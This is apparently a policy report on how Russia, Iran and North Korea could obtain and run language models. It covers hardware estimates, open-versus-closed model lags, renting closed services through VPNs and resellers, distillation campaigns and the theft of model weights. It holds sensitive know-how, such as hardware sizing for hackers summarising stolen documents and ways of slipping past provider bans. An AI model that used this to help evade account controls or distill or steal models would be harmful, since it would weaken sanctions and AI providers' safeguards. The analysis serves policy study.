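An AI weapon does not necessarily use a language model, but people often count every such weapon as evidence about language models. The distinction can be unclear even in careful sources. CSIS's summary, for example, lists YOLO, an object-detection model, with Mistral, Qwen and Llama. Developers have published all four, but a drone that runs YOLO does not need Qwen. None of the four case studies in CSIS's drone report describes a language model on board.

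Official announcements can cause the same confusion. *Russia's Defense Ministry Expands AI and SVOD Adoption* (Khomyakov, 2026) reports that all six groupings of Russian forces have used services from Svod, the Defense Ministry's digital battlefield system. Svod gives soldiers battlefield information, so its wide use doesn't mean that all six groupings use a language model.

The table shows what each use would lose if large open-weight language models were no longer available.

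| Use | Loss without large open models | Main foreign dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Target recognition on Russian drones | None | Smuggled Nvidia Jetson modules and other Western electronics |
| Face recognition in Iran | None | Russian software, Chinese cameras |
| Russian headquarters paperwork | Small if GigaChat is good enough | GPUs for running the model |
| Private document analysis by Iranian or North Korean intelligence | Potentially large | Open weights, and GPUs to run them |

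Only the last use is a strong candidate for dependence on open weights, for the same reasons as Kimsuky's document database.

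## Working out what a downloaded model delivers on the hardware available

An intelligence service that wants to analyze documents privately can download a model's weights for free, but it still needs a machine that can hold and run them. Two formulas give a fair estimate of what a machine can do. They use the model's parameter counts, the amount of memory on the chip, and the speed at which the chip reads that memory. The chip's data sheet lists the last two.

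### Memory, speed and the gain from sharing

The first formula gives the space that the weights take up:

memory for weights in bytes = parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

Developers usually publish weights at 16 or 8 bits per parameter. Users can shrink them by quantisation, which stores each parameter with fewer bits and therefore less precisely. At 4 bits, a model needs a quarter of the memory it needs at 16, and usually loses only a little accuracy. Below 4 bits, its answers tend to get noticeably worse.

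GigaChat 4 has 708 billion parameters, so its weights take up 1,416 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter and 708 at 8. Sber suggests running it on 16 H100s, which have 80 gigabytes of memory each, or 1,280 in total. That is enough for an 8-bit version but not a 16-bit one. At 4 bits, the weights would take up 354 gigabytes and fit on eight H100s.

The second formula gives the highest speed one user can expect:

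tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes of active weights

Memory bandwidth is the rate at which a chip reads its memory. To produce a token, the chip has to read every active weight, and for a single user this takes longer than the arithmetic. The maximum speed in tokens per second is therefore the bandwidth divided by the size of the active weights in bytes, and real software often reaches half to three-quarters of that. In a mixture-of-experts model, all the parameters take up memory but only the active ones affect speed, so confusing the two counts causes as large an error here as in the training formula.

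A chip that is poor for training can be quite good for running models. The RTX 2070, the 2018 gaming card that South Korean researchers probably meant, has about a twentieth of an H100's useful arithmetic speed. But it reads memory at 448 gigabytes a second, more than an eighth of the H100's 3,350. For this reason, *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) compares chips by their arithmetic, their memory and the links between chips.

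The main threshold in the US chip rules is based only on arithmetic performance. Nvidia's H20, designed for the Chinese market, has less than half the performance needed to reach it, but has more and faster memory than an H100. Smuggled H20s would therefore help a country run downloaded models much more than train its own.

A model also needs working memory for the text it is handling. The software saves intermediate results for each token so that it doesn't have to reprocess the whole text to generate the next one. For Llama 3.1 8B, these results take up about 0.13 megabytes per token, or roughly a gigabyte for a document of 8,000 tokens (about 6,000 English words).

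A chip can produce many more tokens a second in total when it serves several people at once, because it can read the weights once and produce a token for each person. On an RTX 2070, a single user of an 8-billion-parameter model gets at most 112 tokens a second. Eight users with 2,000 tokens of text apiece get up to 73 tokens a second each, or nearly 590 in total.

### Three model sizes

At 4 bits per parameter, an 8-billion-parameter model takes up 4 gigabytes and fits on an old 8-gigabyte gaming card. The software also uses some of the card's memory, which leaves about 3 gigabytes for working memory, enough for 23,000 tokens.

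Suppose a hacking group wants summaries of 10,000 stolen documents, each 3,000 tokens long. Reading one document takes about 4.8 × 10^13 operations, or 2.4 seconds at 20 trillion useful operations per second. Writing a 200-token summary adds about half a second if the card handles eight documents at a time. One card would finish the collection in about eight hours. A model of this size would make a fair number of mistakes, but it could show an analyst which documents to read first.

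A 32-billion-parameter model takes up 16 gigabytes, so it doesn't fit on the same card, but it can still run on older hardware. Three such cards in one computer can each hold a third of the layers and process them in sequence, producing at most 28 tokens a second. Alternatively, one card can hold as much of the model as fits, with the other 9 gigabytes or so in the computer's ordinary memory. A 2018 desktop reads that memory at only about 43 gigabytes a second, which limits the model to about four tokens a second, slower than most people read.

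Mixture-of-experts models suit ordinary memory much better than dense models do. The Qwen model with 80 billion parameters, of which 3 billion are active, takes up 40 gigabytes of memory, but the computer reads only 1.5 gigabytes per token. A desktop with 64 gigabytes of memory and no GPU could run it at up to 28 tokens a second. Counting only a country's GPUs would miss such machines.

A trillion-parameter model takes up 500 gigabytes, so it needs something like a server with eight 80-gigabyte chips, or 640 gigabytes in all. At $30,000–40,000 per chip, the chips alone cost $240,000–320,000. Nvidia sold the A100 with either 40 or 80 gigabytes, and eight of the 40-gigabyte version can't hold the model. In principle, 63 old gaming cards could hold the weights, but they would have to be spread across a dozen or more computers, and a fault in any one would stop the model.

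### How many servers 1,000 agents need

An AI agent works through a task in many steps, running programs and reading the results. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) counts an agent as one continuously running session of a model. An agent that never stops works 168 hours a week, so 1,000 of them work as many hours as 4,200 full-time employees, though the quality of the work varies.

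An estimate of the hardware for 1,000 agents needs several assumptions:

- The model has a trillion parameters at 4 bits.
- Each server has eight 80-gigabyte H100s, and the software takes up 20 gigabytes of the total.
- Each agent keeps 60,000 tokens of text in working memory.
- The model compresses its working memory as DeepSeek V3 does, to about 0.07 megabytes per token.

Each agent then needs 4.2 gigabytes of memory. A server has 120 gigabytes left after the weights and software, enough for 28 agents. Running 1,000 agents would take 36 servers with 288 chips in total. The chips alone would cost $8.6–11.5 million, before any smuggling premium.

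The agents would be fast enough. With its memory full, the server reads at most 620 gigabytes to generate one more token for all the agents. Eight H100s can do that 43 times a second, so each agent might get 20 tokens a second in practice.

The model's design can matter more than its size. The table keeps the other assumptions and changes only the model.

| Model at 4 bits | Weights | Working memory per agent | Agents per server | Servers for 1,000 agents |
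|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trillion parameters, DeepSeek-style compression | 500 GB | 4.2 GB | 28 | 36 |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 16 GB | 15.7 GB | 38 | 27 |
| Qwen with 80 billion parameters, 3 billion active | 40 GB | 1.5 GB | about 390 | 3 |

Qwen-2.5-32B has about 3 per cent as many parameters as the largest model but needs three-quarters as many servers, because its older design stores far more data for each token.

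The least certain assumption is how much text each agent keeps. At 20,000 tokens per agent, the trillion-parameter model would need 12 servers for 1,000 agents, and at 200,000 it would need 125. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) presents a test of agentic coding with up to a million tokens. At that length, a server could hold only one agent.

Discarding the working memory between steps would not help. Downing (2026) reports in *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode* that agents mostly reread text they have already seen. In AgentX, the software can reuse saved results for more than 95 per cent of that text. Without those results, 28 agents that each took a step every 30 seconds would need to read a total of 56,000 tokens a second. An eight-H100 server can process roughly 50,000, so it could not keep up with the reading alone. The server can, however, move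 an agent's working memory elsewhere while the agent waits for a program to finish. If half the agents were waiting at any time, 18 servers might be enough.

### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

In early December 2026, the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best closed one. Raschka (2026) measured this lag in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* by finding when a publicly available closed model first matched each open model's score on the Progress Index from Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company.

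On December 3, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368 points. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models with 337, a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, scored 323, which put it 177 days behind. These gaps grow daily until somebody publishes a better open model, so Kimi's was only 64 days when its weights came out on November 4. The gaps also leave out any stronger models that companies haven't released.

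Other estimates are slightly longer. Using its own index, Epoch AI puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates about 4.4 months by comparing the length of the tasks models can complete.

Public tests probably understate how far open models lag. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 tests and finds a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on those with private questions. Developers can deliberately prepare a model for a public test, or unintentionally train it on web pages that contain the answers.

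Amazon (2026) published scores that fit this pattern. On the DeepSWE coding test, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 77.9 per cent, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 at 71.3. Amazon also tested the models on coding tasks from its own businesses that it had kept out of Ergo's training. On those, Opus 5.5 scored 85.3, Ergo 65.4 and Kimi 58.6. Amazon's choice of tasks may have favoured Ergo, but the company had no reason to exaggerate the lead of Opus 5.5, a closed rival.

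An average also hides large differences between tasks. Kimi K3.1 Pro almost equals Opus 5.5 at command-line work, scoring 65.7 per cent against 66.4. But *Kimi K3.1 Pro 출시* (2026) reports two tests on which it trails closed models badly, with scores of 39.4 against 65.8 on hard academic questions without tools and 31.5 against 65.0 on rebuilding whole programs. An analyst should therefore look for the test closest to the intended use. The overall index may overstate Kimi's hacking ability, because Moonshot removed cyberattack data from its training.

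The three-month gap applies only to hardware that can run the model it is based on. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 104 billion are active. *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* (问舟, 2026) puts the size of its weights at about 5.6 terabytes at 16 bits and 1.4 terabytes at 4 bits, and says that a single machine with consumer graphics cards has practically no chance of running it.

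| Model | Parameters (active) | Weights at 4 bits | Smallest suitable hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 billion (all) | 4 GB | One 8 GB gaming card |
| Qwen3-32B | 32 billion (all) | 16 GB | One 24 GB card, or three 8 GB cards |
| GigaChat 4 | 708 billion (41 billion) | 354 GB | One server with eight 80 GB chips |
| Amazon Ergo | 1.1 trillion (55 billion) | 550 GB | One such server, with little memory to spare |
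| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2.8 trillion (104 billion) | 1,400 GB | Three such servers |

The owner of a single eight-chip server can therefore run Ergo but not Kimi, which leaves them about six months behind the closed leader instead of three. Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026) quotes TechCrunch's warning that Amazon optimised Ergo for its own chips, so it is unclear how easily others can run it at first, although it works with the usual free software.

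Kimi could run without a GPU on a server with enough ordinary memory. A two-processor server from around 2021 can hold 2 terabytes of memory and read about 400 gigabytes a second. It has to read Kimi's active weights, which take up 52 gigabytes, for each token, so it can generate at most about eight tokens a second. That might suit one analyst who asks short questions and can wait for the answers, but the server would need several minutes to read a long document and couldn't support a team.

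Epoch AI found in 2025 that the best open models that could run on a top consumer gaming GPU, with 32 gigabytes of memory, trailed the frontier by a year or less. Models small enough for an 8-gigabyte card would be further behind.

### What the known chips can run

North Korea's older gaming cards can run 8-billion-parameter models. The country could also run larger models by combining cards or by keeping mixture-of-experts models in ordinary memory. If its chatbot, Fountain of Wisdom, uses an 8-billion-parameter model, a hundred such cards could serve about 800 people at once. The hardware is therefore sufficient for a public demonstration, or for the document searches that the Kimsuky hackers seem to be testing. There is no public evidence that North Korea has the servers it would need to run Ergo or Kimi, but a few smuggled ones would be enough, and outsiders could easily miss them.

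Iran can do more with downloaded models than its training capacity suggests. A university department could get roughly a few dozen top GPUs at most, which would make up three to five servers, enough to run Kimi K3.1 Pro for a small group. Universities and research centres could buy 400 to 500 chips with their National Development Fund money. Those chips would run some 1,400 to 1,700 agents on the assumptions above, but training GigaChat 3 Ultra on them would take about six to seven months. These figures show only what the money could buy, since nobody has reported that the institutions spent it on chips or pooled them.

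Russia can run any open-weight model available today. Sber used 32 H100s just to evaluate one of its own models, and those have more than enough memory for Kimi K3.1 Pro. If the bank has one or two thousand H100s, as its releases suggest, it could run 3,500 to 7,000 agents. But chips running agents full-time can't also train the next GigaChat, which may be one reason Sber was looking for Chinese chips.

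None of these numbers is large by world standards. Li and Bye estimate that chips produced from 2025 to 2027 could support about 1.9 billion agents running the open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro. Sanctioned countries can get nearly the same models as everyone else but can run far fewer copies.

### Why old chips become more useful

A fixed stock of chips becomes more useful as developers publish better models of the same size. In the Persian-language tests, for example, the unmodified Llama 3.1 8B scored about 14 points higher than PersianMind, an adaptation of the year-older Llama 2 7B. The newer model is only slightly larger and runs on the same gaming card.

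The best-known measure of this progress is about price. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate that the cost of reaching a given test score has fallen 13-fold a year. OpenAI's o3 model scored 75 per cent on a set of PhD-level science questions in January 2025, at 30 cents a question. Under 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did equally well for 0.04 cents a question. The cost falls fastest at first, at a rate of 75-fold a year when a score is newly reached and 4.7-fold a year two years later.

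Someone with a fixed set of old chips gets only part of this gain. The 13-fold figure reflects models that need less computing, but it also includes the effect of newer chips. TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast* (2026) points out that it includes price cuts by providers too.

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, tried to separate these causes. They found that the price of a given benchmark score fell five- to tenfold a year between April 2024 and late 2025. To remove the effect of competition, they looked only at open-weight models, which any company can offer and which should therefore sell for little more than they cost to run. After they also adjusted for falling hardware prices, the decline was about threefold a year, which they attribute to better models and software.

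If that rate held, a server could answer nine times as many questions of a given difficulty after two years. The 13-fold figure would imply 169 times as many. The threefold estimate uses earlier data and different methods from Epoch AI's, so it can't show exactly how much of the 13-fold fall is due to better models. But it is a much better guide to the value of old chips.

Even a threefold gain may be an overestimate for a small card. Some of the progress came from mixture-of-experts models, which reduce computation but not memory use, and an 8-gigabyte card still can't hold one with 80 billion parameters. Newer models also tend to reason at length before answering. At the card's ceiling of 112 tokens a second, a direct answer of 300 tokens takes about three seconds, while one that needs 10,000 tokens of reasoning takes about a minute and a half. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) found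 that this extra text had cancelled out the fall in token prices, so buyers were no longer paying less per completed task.

### What fine-tuning costs

Hardware that can run a model can often fine-tune it too. The earlier training formula applies to both pretraining and fine-tuning, which differ in compute almost entirely because of the number of tokens. Repeating Meta's pretraining of Llama 3 8B would take three weeks on 1,000 H100s. Fine-tuning the model on 50,000 examples of 1,000 tokens each, or 50 million tokens, takes 2.4 × 10^18 operations, 1/300,000 of the number needed for pretraining. One H100 could do that in under two hours, and an RTX 2070 in about a day and a half.

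Memory is the harder limit. Adjusting every parameter takes about 16 bytes per parameter, or 128 gigabytes for an 8-billion-parameter model, far more than a gaming card has. LoRA, the method used for the larger PersianLLaMA, avoids most of this memory use by training only a small set of extra weights. It can barely fit an 8-billion-parameter model in 8 gigabytes if the original weights are stored at 4 bits and the training examples are short. For a trillion-parameter model, adjusting all the weights would take 16 terabytes, or 25 eight-chip servers, while LoRA might need only one or two servers.

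Fine-tuning with this little computing can teach a model military vocabulary or the format of an intelligence report, but it seldom makes the model much more capable. Developers who achieve that use far more computing. For example, T-Bank's 140 billion tokens of extra training for its first T-pro would have taken one eight-H100 server more than three months.

Moonshot went much further with Kimi K3.1 Pro, putting the existing K3 through a large programme of reinforcement learning across hundreds of subject areas, with no new pretraining. Reinforcement learning has the model attempt each task many times, so the developer needs a great deal of computing power for inference as well as for training. A country with a few servers could not have turned K3 into K3.1 Pro, though it could adapt K3.1 Pro to its own documents.

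## Weighing the other routes: rented access, copying and theft

A country that can't train a good model itself may not need open weights, because it could pay for a closed service, rent chips abroad, train a model on another model's answers, or steal a closed model's weights. To compare these alternatives, it is enough to know what each costs, how good a model it provides, who else can see the work, and how easily someone can cut off access.

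The most important measure depends on the user. A propagandist will publish the results anyway and mainly needs to hide who paid for them. An intelligence service that wants summaries of stolen letters cares more about keeping the letters private.

### Closed services through foreign accounts

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic offers its models in any of the three countries. People there still reach them through VPNs, which make their traffic seem to come from another country, or through resellers with accounts abroad.

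Price is seldom an obstacle. If a closed model costs $5 per million tokens read and $25 per million written, summarising 10,000 documents of 3,000 tokens each, at 200 tokens per summary, would cost $200. Even if a reseller charged five times as much, the job would cost far less than one modern GPU.

There is plenty of evidence that Russians and Iranians use rented access. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes a cluster of Russian accounts that promoted a supposed expert community in Israel. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content* that the users hid behind VPNs. Basu (2026) recounts in *Anthropic report* how an Iran-linked operation used Claude to help target US naval forces. In October, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described another Russian influence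 campaign and an Iranian one.

The Russian campaign in that last pair, which ran a fake research centre in Latin America, may not have depended on ChatGPT. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that much of the centre's published material was original work by local employees, who apparently didn't know they were working for Russians.

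Two Russian cases that Anthropic published in September 2026 show the weaknesses of rented access more clearly. In the first, a small team used Claude to write software for a swarm of attack drones. Anthropic thinks they were freelancers and could not verify their claim that the Defence Ministry helped fund them. The team began in mid-May, and Anthropic had banned the accounts by the end of August, so they had Claude's help for at most three and a half months.

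The team still had the code that Claude wrote before the ban. Losing access hurts a programmer less than someone who needs the model every day, because finished software keeps working. The team's design also put a small language model on each drone to decide whether to attack, observe or return to base. That model had to work without a connection to Claude, so the team needed weights they could copy onto the drone. Anthropic doesn't name the model, but an open release is the most likely source.

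In the second case, a self-described procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau used Claude to look for goods with both civilian and military uses. The user also had Claude help write briefings for a director that openly described the purchases as a way around European trade controls. Anthropic could read the briefings and later described them publicly, whereas they would have stayed inside the bureau if the user had run a local model.

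Resellers make requests harder to keep secret. According to Anthropic, some save their customers' conversations and sell them to AI developers as training data. The Chinese company MiniMax set up its own reseller through a shell company, apparently to collect such conversations. A Russian or Iranian customer of such a service would expose each request to the reseller, the American provider and possibly a third company.

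Providers can close an account quickly, but keeping the user from coming back is much harder, and the Financial Times compares the effort to whack-a-mole. Identity checks may help. When Anthropic sees signs that somebody is using an account from Russia, Iran or another unsupported country, it can demand proof of identity and ban anyone who doesn't provide it. But honest users in those countries lose access too, and a state agency can probably find somebody abroad to pass the check.

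Rented models are high quality, though covert users don't always get a provider's best one. OpenAI told the Financial Times that its most advanced models were "not broadly available for use". In the September report, Anthropic found no misuse of its Fable or Mythos-class models apart from one distillation case, and the other cases involved the weaker Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Some users of the stronger models may have escaped detection, but comparing the best open model with the best closed one probably overstates what a hacker gains by renting.

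### Paid Chinese services

Chinese companies also sell access to models on their own servers. These models can be as good as the best open-weight ones, and small users don't have to buy hardware.

Whoever runs a hosted service can read its users' requests, and sometimes other people can too. Anthropic found that DeepSeek had passed some customers' requests to Claude without telling them and returned Claude's answers. One of these customers was an IT operator working with data from a Russian government agency linked to the Defence Ministry. The operator's requests contained working login details for a Russian government database, so an American company received those details.

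The page doesn't establish that the agency had approved the use of DeepSeek, and one careless contractor would explain everything in the account. It still documents defence-linked Russian data going through a paid Chinese service, and shows that choosing a Chinese provider doesn't keep data away from the United States.

DeepSeek and Moonshot both did this. In one ten-day period, Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude, mostly to Opus, while its customers thought they were using Kimi. Anyone testing the Kimi service's quality then might have been measuring Claude. A provider can't swap the model this way when the weights are on the user's own machine.

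Beijing has less reason than Washington to cut off Russian or Iranian customers. But a Chinese company that also sells to the rest of the world might drop them to avoid American sanctions.

### Renting foreign chips

A country can also rent the hardware and supply the model itself. At $4.67 an hour for each Nvidia H200, a server with eight of them rents for about $900 a day, or $327,000 a year. Buying eight top GPUs costs $240,000–320,000 before any smuggling premium, so renting is cheaper for projects shorter than about nine months. Renting three such servers, enough to run Kimi K3.1 Pro, would cost roughly $2,700 a day.

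Renting chips provides the hardware, which is what North Korea lacks most, but most renters would still need to download an open-weight model to run on them. Russia could also use rented chips for training. A cluster equivalent to 760 H100s, the size at which the new American licensing rule applies, could train GigaChat 3 Ultra in a little under four months.

In a study for 38 North, Hyuk Kim warns that North Korea could use shell companies to rent cloud computing for military AI, according to DatacenterDynamics. Kim argues that this is possible but does not accuse any cloud provider of having a North Korean customer.

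North Korea's record of evading sanctions gives the argument some support. Arnold (2026), in *Algorithms of Evasion*, a study for the British defence institute RUSI, notes that a UN panel documented hundreds of successful North Korean sanctions violations between 2009 and 2024. North Korea and Iran have both used front companies to hide the real buyer. A state that can disguise a purchase of machine parts could probably disguise a server rental, but these cases don't show that it has done so. Arnold recommends that governments set liability rules for cloud companies and require them to check who their customers are, much as banks do.

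The best documented case of renting is a small one from Russia. A drone team described by Anthropic rented a GPU host to train its models, including one that sorted objects in combat footage into friend and enemy. Anthropic doesn't say where the host was. If it was in Russia, the case shows only that Russians rent GPUs from other Russians.

Renting chips is more private than using a chatbot, because the cloud company has no routine need to read the requests. But the company controls the machine and could inspect it or hand it to investigators. It can also end the rental at any time. The customer would lose anything stored only on that server, but could load a copy of the same open-weight model onto another one.

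### How distillation works

In distillation, developers collect answers from a strong model, called the teacher, and train a weaker one, called the student, to imitate them. The teacher's answers to hard problems often include the working as well as the result, so the student gets thousands of worked examples that would be expensive to commission from experts.

Companies routinely use distillation, which trains one model on another's answers, to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. In January 2025 DeepSeek fine-tuned several Qwen and Llama models on about 800,000 examples, most of them generated with its R1 model, and published the resulting models. Most providers of closed models forbid customers to use the models' answers to build a competitor.

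The student needs a base model before any of this can begin. Suppose a laboratory wants to improve a 32-billion-parameter model with a million answers of 2,000 tokens each. At $25 per million tokens, the answers would cost $50,000. By the training formula, one pass through them takes:

6 × 32 billion × 2 billion ≈ 3.8 × 10^20 operations

A server with eight H100s could do that in about 34 hours. The same server would need nearly 35 years to repeat Alibaba's pretraining of the base model, Qwen-2.5-32B, which the laboratory could download instead.

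For Iran and North Korea, distillation therefore supplements open weights rather than replacing them. They could distil into a small base model they trained themselves, but a weak student model can absorb only part of a strong teacher model's knowledge. Russia is different because Sber could use GigaChat 4 as the student.

The student model usually remains worse than its teacher, especially on problems unlike those in the examples. Providers also try to make their answers less useful for copying. Claude, for instance, gives users a summary of its reasoning instead of the full text. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), a joint advisory by the NSA, CISA and FBI, recommends subtly changing the answers that suspected distillers receive. A laboratory that trains on the altered answers might not notice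 the damage until much later.

Distillers can avoid such problems by using an open-weight model as the teacher. They can run it on their own machines without an account that a provider could close, read all its reasoning, and generate as many answers as their chips allow.

### Who has distilled American models

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published in February, made the first detailed accusations of the year. It reported 16 million exchanges (each a request and its answer) with Claude by DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

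By September, Anthropic had identified campaigns by seven laboratories. It gave volumes for five of them, but the periods ranged from 14 days to three months, so the totals alone are misleading.

| Company | Exchanges | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| DeepSeek | 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Moonshot | 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
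| Z.ai (Zhipu) | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

Alibaba's total is more than 12 times DeepSeek's, but its daily average is only about twice as high. The other two laboratories were MiniMax and SenseTime, which bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors.

Even Alibaba's campaign could not replace pretraining. Anthropic doesn't publish the average length of the exchanges, but at 2,000 tokens each they would total about 300 billion tokens, less than 1 per cent of the text used to pretrain Qwen3-235B. Long programming sessions could raise the total tenfold, but it would still be under a tenth of the pretraining text.

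Anthropic has an interest in these accusations, because it competes with the companies it accuses and campaigns for the chip controls that restrain them. It argues that distillation is a reason to keep the controls, because doing it on a large scale requires advanced chips. Tian Feng, formerly of SenseTime's research institute, told the Chinese state newspaper Global Times that the accusations reflected "technological hegemony anxiety" (Chen and Zhang, 2026, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*). Tian also pointed out that distillation is common throughout the industry. Anthropic agrees, but objects to the false identities and the lack of permission.

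The American agencies back the main accusation. They name DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, and think the Chinese government probably knew. But they were careless with dates. Their advisory lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 that September, so neither can have contributed to the original R1, which came out in January 2025. DeepSeek may have used them for later versions of V3.

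The companies in both accounts are all Chinese, but this doesn't rule out a Russian, Iranian or North Korean distiller. A campaign of a million exchanges would be less than 1 per cent of the size of Alibaba's and much harder to notice. The closest Russian lead is the synthetic text used to train GigaChat 3.1 Ultra. Sber hasn't disclosed where that text came from, and could have generated all of it with its own models or with open ones.

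The three countries also benefit from distillation that others have done. The agencies say Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, which it then developed into Kimi K3.1 Pro. If that is right, an engineer in Tehran who downloads Kimi gets some of Claude's ability without opening a Claude account. Moonshot has already paid to collect Claude's answers, build the base model and train it on them.

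### How well laboratories protect their weights

Stealing a closed model's weights would give a country the model itself instead of an imitation. Developers can't just keep the weights offline, because their servers use them to answer customers.

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), written by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues for the American research organisation RAND, provides the usual framework for judging how well laboratories protect their models' weights. The study identifies 38 distinct methods of attack, according to a summary by the security company Irregular, whose chief executive co-wrote the study. Irregular's summary, also titled *Securing AI Model Weights*, explains how the study rates each method for different attackers. The study's five security levels describe the strongest attacker that a laboratory could probably stop.

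| Level | Attacker | Approximate resources |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional making opportunistic attempts | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Cybercrime group or insider | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading state service, ordinary operation | 100 people, one year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | Most capable states, top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

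Russia's intelligence services belong in the last two rows. North Korea and Iran are harder to place, but North Korean hackers have repeatedly broken into well-funded companies. The FBI says they stole about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit in February 2025. A laboratory at SL3 would probably not stop a determined attempt by hackers this skilled.

Outsiders can't be confident which security level each laboratory has reached. In *Security*, an undated talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker said that the levels were not public and that some laboratories still kept weights on researchers' own computers, but expected them to move the weights entirely into data centres. When Anthropic tightened its security in May 2025, its policy covered attacks by most criminal groups but not by state programmes that specifically targeted the company.

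Work on SL5, the highest security level, was still at an early stage in 2026. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, published in May, is the first version of a detailed standard for data centres able to withstand attacks that states treat as a top priority. A laboratory could be well protected without following a published standard, but until recently it would have had to work out for itself what SL5 required.

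Public reports would be a poor guide to how often theft succeeds. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so a laboratory might never notice the theft, or might notice and choose not to disclose it.

### North Korea's nearest approaches

North Korea's undercover IT workers could give the state a way into AI companies, although most take jobs to earn money. 38 North reports that some also have permission to steal their employers' intellectual property, and some specifically look for jobs in AI development.

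In one case it describes, a worker got an interview with an AI-focused organisation through a recruiter in Florida. The worker fed the interviewer's questions into a language model and read out the answers, and the interview seemed to go well. About 20 other companies showed interest in the worker for AI jobs that same day. The account relies on an unpublished investigator's analysis and doesn't establish that the worker was hired or stole anything.

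A job at an AI company also doesn't by itself give someone access to frontier weights. Many such companies build products on other companies' models and have no valuable weights of their own. At a large laboratory, a remote contractor who works on the website shouldn't be able to open the flagship model's weights.

Such a worker is more likely to bring home know-how. RAND found in a follow-up study that technical insights are much harder to contain than weights, because they are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's memories. North Korea could use knowledge of how to fine-tune models and run them efficiently, because it can apply that knowledge on the chips it has. Techniques for training on 10,000 GPUs would be of little use there, though Sber might pay well for them.

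Hackers can also break into AI companies through software the companies install. In March 2026, hackers added malicious code to Axios, a free package, unrelated to the news site, that programmers use to send web requests. Developers download the package tens of millions of times a week. Google attributed the attack to a North Korean group known mainly for stealing money.

OpenAI was among those affected. One of its automated processes downloaded the altered package while handling the certificate that identifies its Mac applications as genuine. OpenAI traced the root cause to a misconfiguration, because the process was not set to use a fixed version of outside code or to wait before accepting newly released packages. The company replaced the certificate and reported finding no evidence that the attackers had reached user data, its internal systems or its intellectual property. The package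 is very widely used, which suggests that the hackers were not targeting OpenAI in particular, but the incident shows that North Korean code can get inside a leading laboratory's development process.

Neither route is theft of model weights. A report that North Korea "infiltrated" an AI company could refer to payroll fraud, a stolen password or a copied model. Only a copied model would give North Korea a substitute for open releases.

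### What a thief could do with the file

A stolen model needs the same kind of hardware as a downloaded one. Closed developers seldom publish their models' sizes, but if one had 3 trillion parameters, its weights would take up 1.5 terabytes at 4 bits each and need three servers, each with eight 80-gigabyte chips. The 24 chips would cost $720,000–960,000. North Korea's known gaming cards would be no help in running such a model, so a small open-weight model would be more useful to North Korea than a huge stolen one.

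The thief also needs software to run the weights. Open-weight developers publish configuration files and work with the makers of free programs that run their models. A closed model may have an unpublished design, and its software may be written for chips that the thief doesn't own. Russian engineers could probably rebuild the missing parts given enough time, or steal the code too.

A stolen model keeps working but doesn't improve, so its lead over free models shrinks as they get better. Given the gap in early December 2026, a thief who took the leading public model would stay ahead of the best free one for about three months, or for eight to ten months if tests with private questions are the better guide. A thief who stole a model before its public release would stay ahead for longer.

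If someone's only server can hold Amazon's Ergo but not Kimi, a stolen model that also fits on it keeps its advantage over the free models for about six months. Staying ahead would take a new theft every three to six months, with a risk of being caught each time.

Russia could get more lasting value from one theft. Sber could study the stolen model's design, train GigaChat on its outputs without a provider monitoring the process, or continue pretraining the model on Russian text. Iran could do some of this on a smaller scale. With the $10 million that RAND associates with an ordinary state operation, North Korea could instead buy a good deal of smuggled hardware and run free open-weight models on it.

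### The routes compared

The table assumes that users of open weights run them on hardware in the country. The last column covers public evidence from the three countries, not how well each route would work.

| Route | Cost | Quality | Secrecy | How easily others can cut it off | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed service through foreign accounts | Low for each task | Very high, but the best models may be restricted | Poor, because the provider and any reseller can read requests | Easily, though users often return | Many cases from all three countries |
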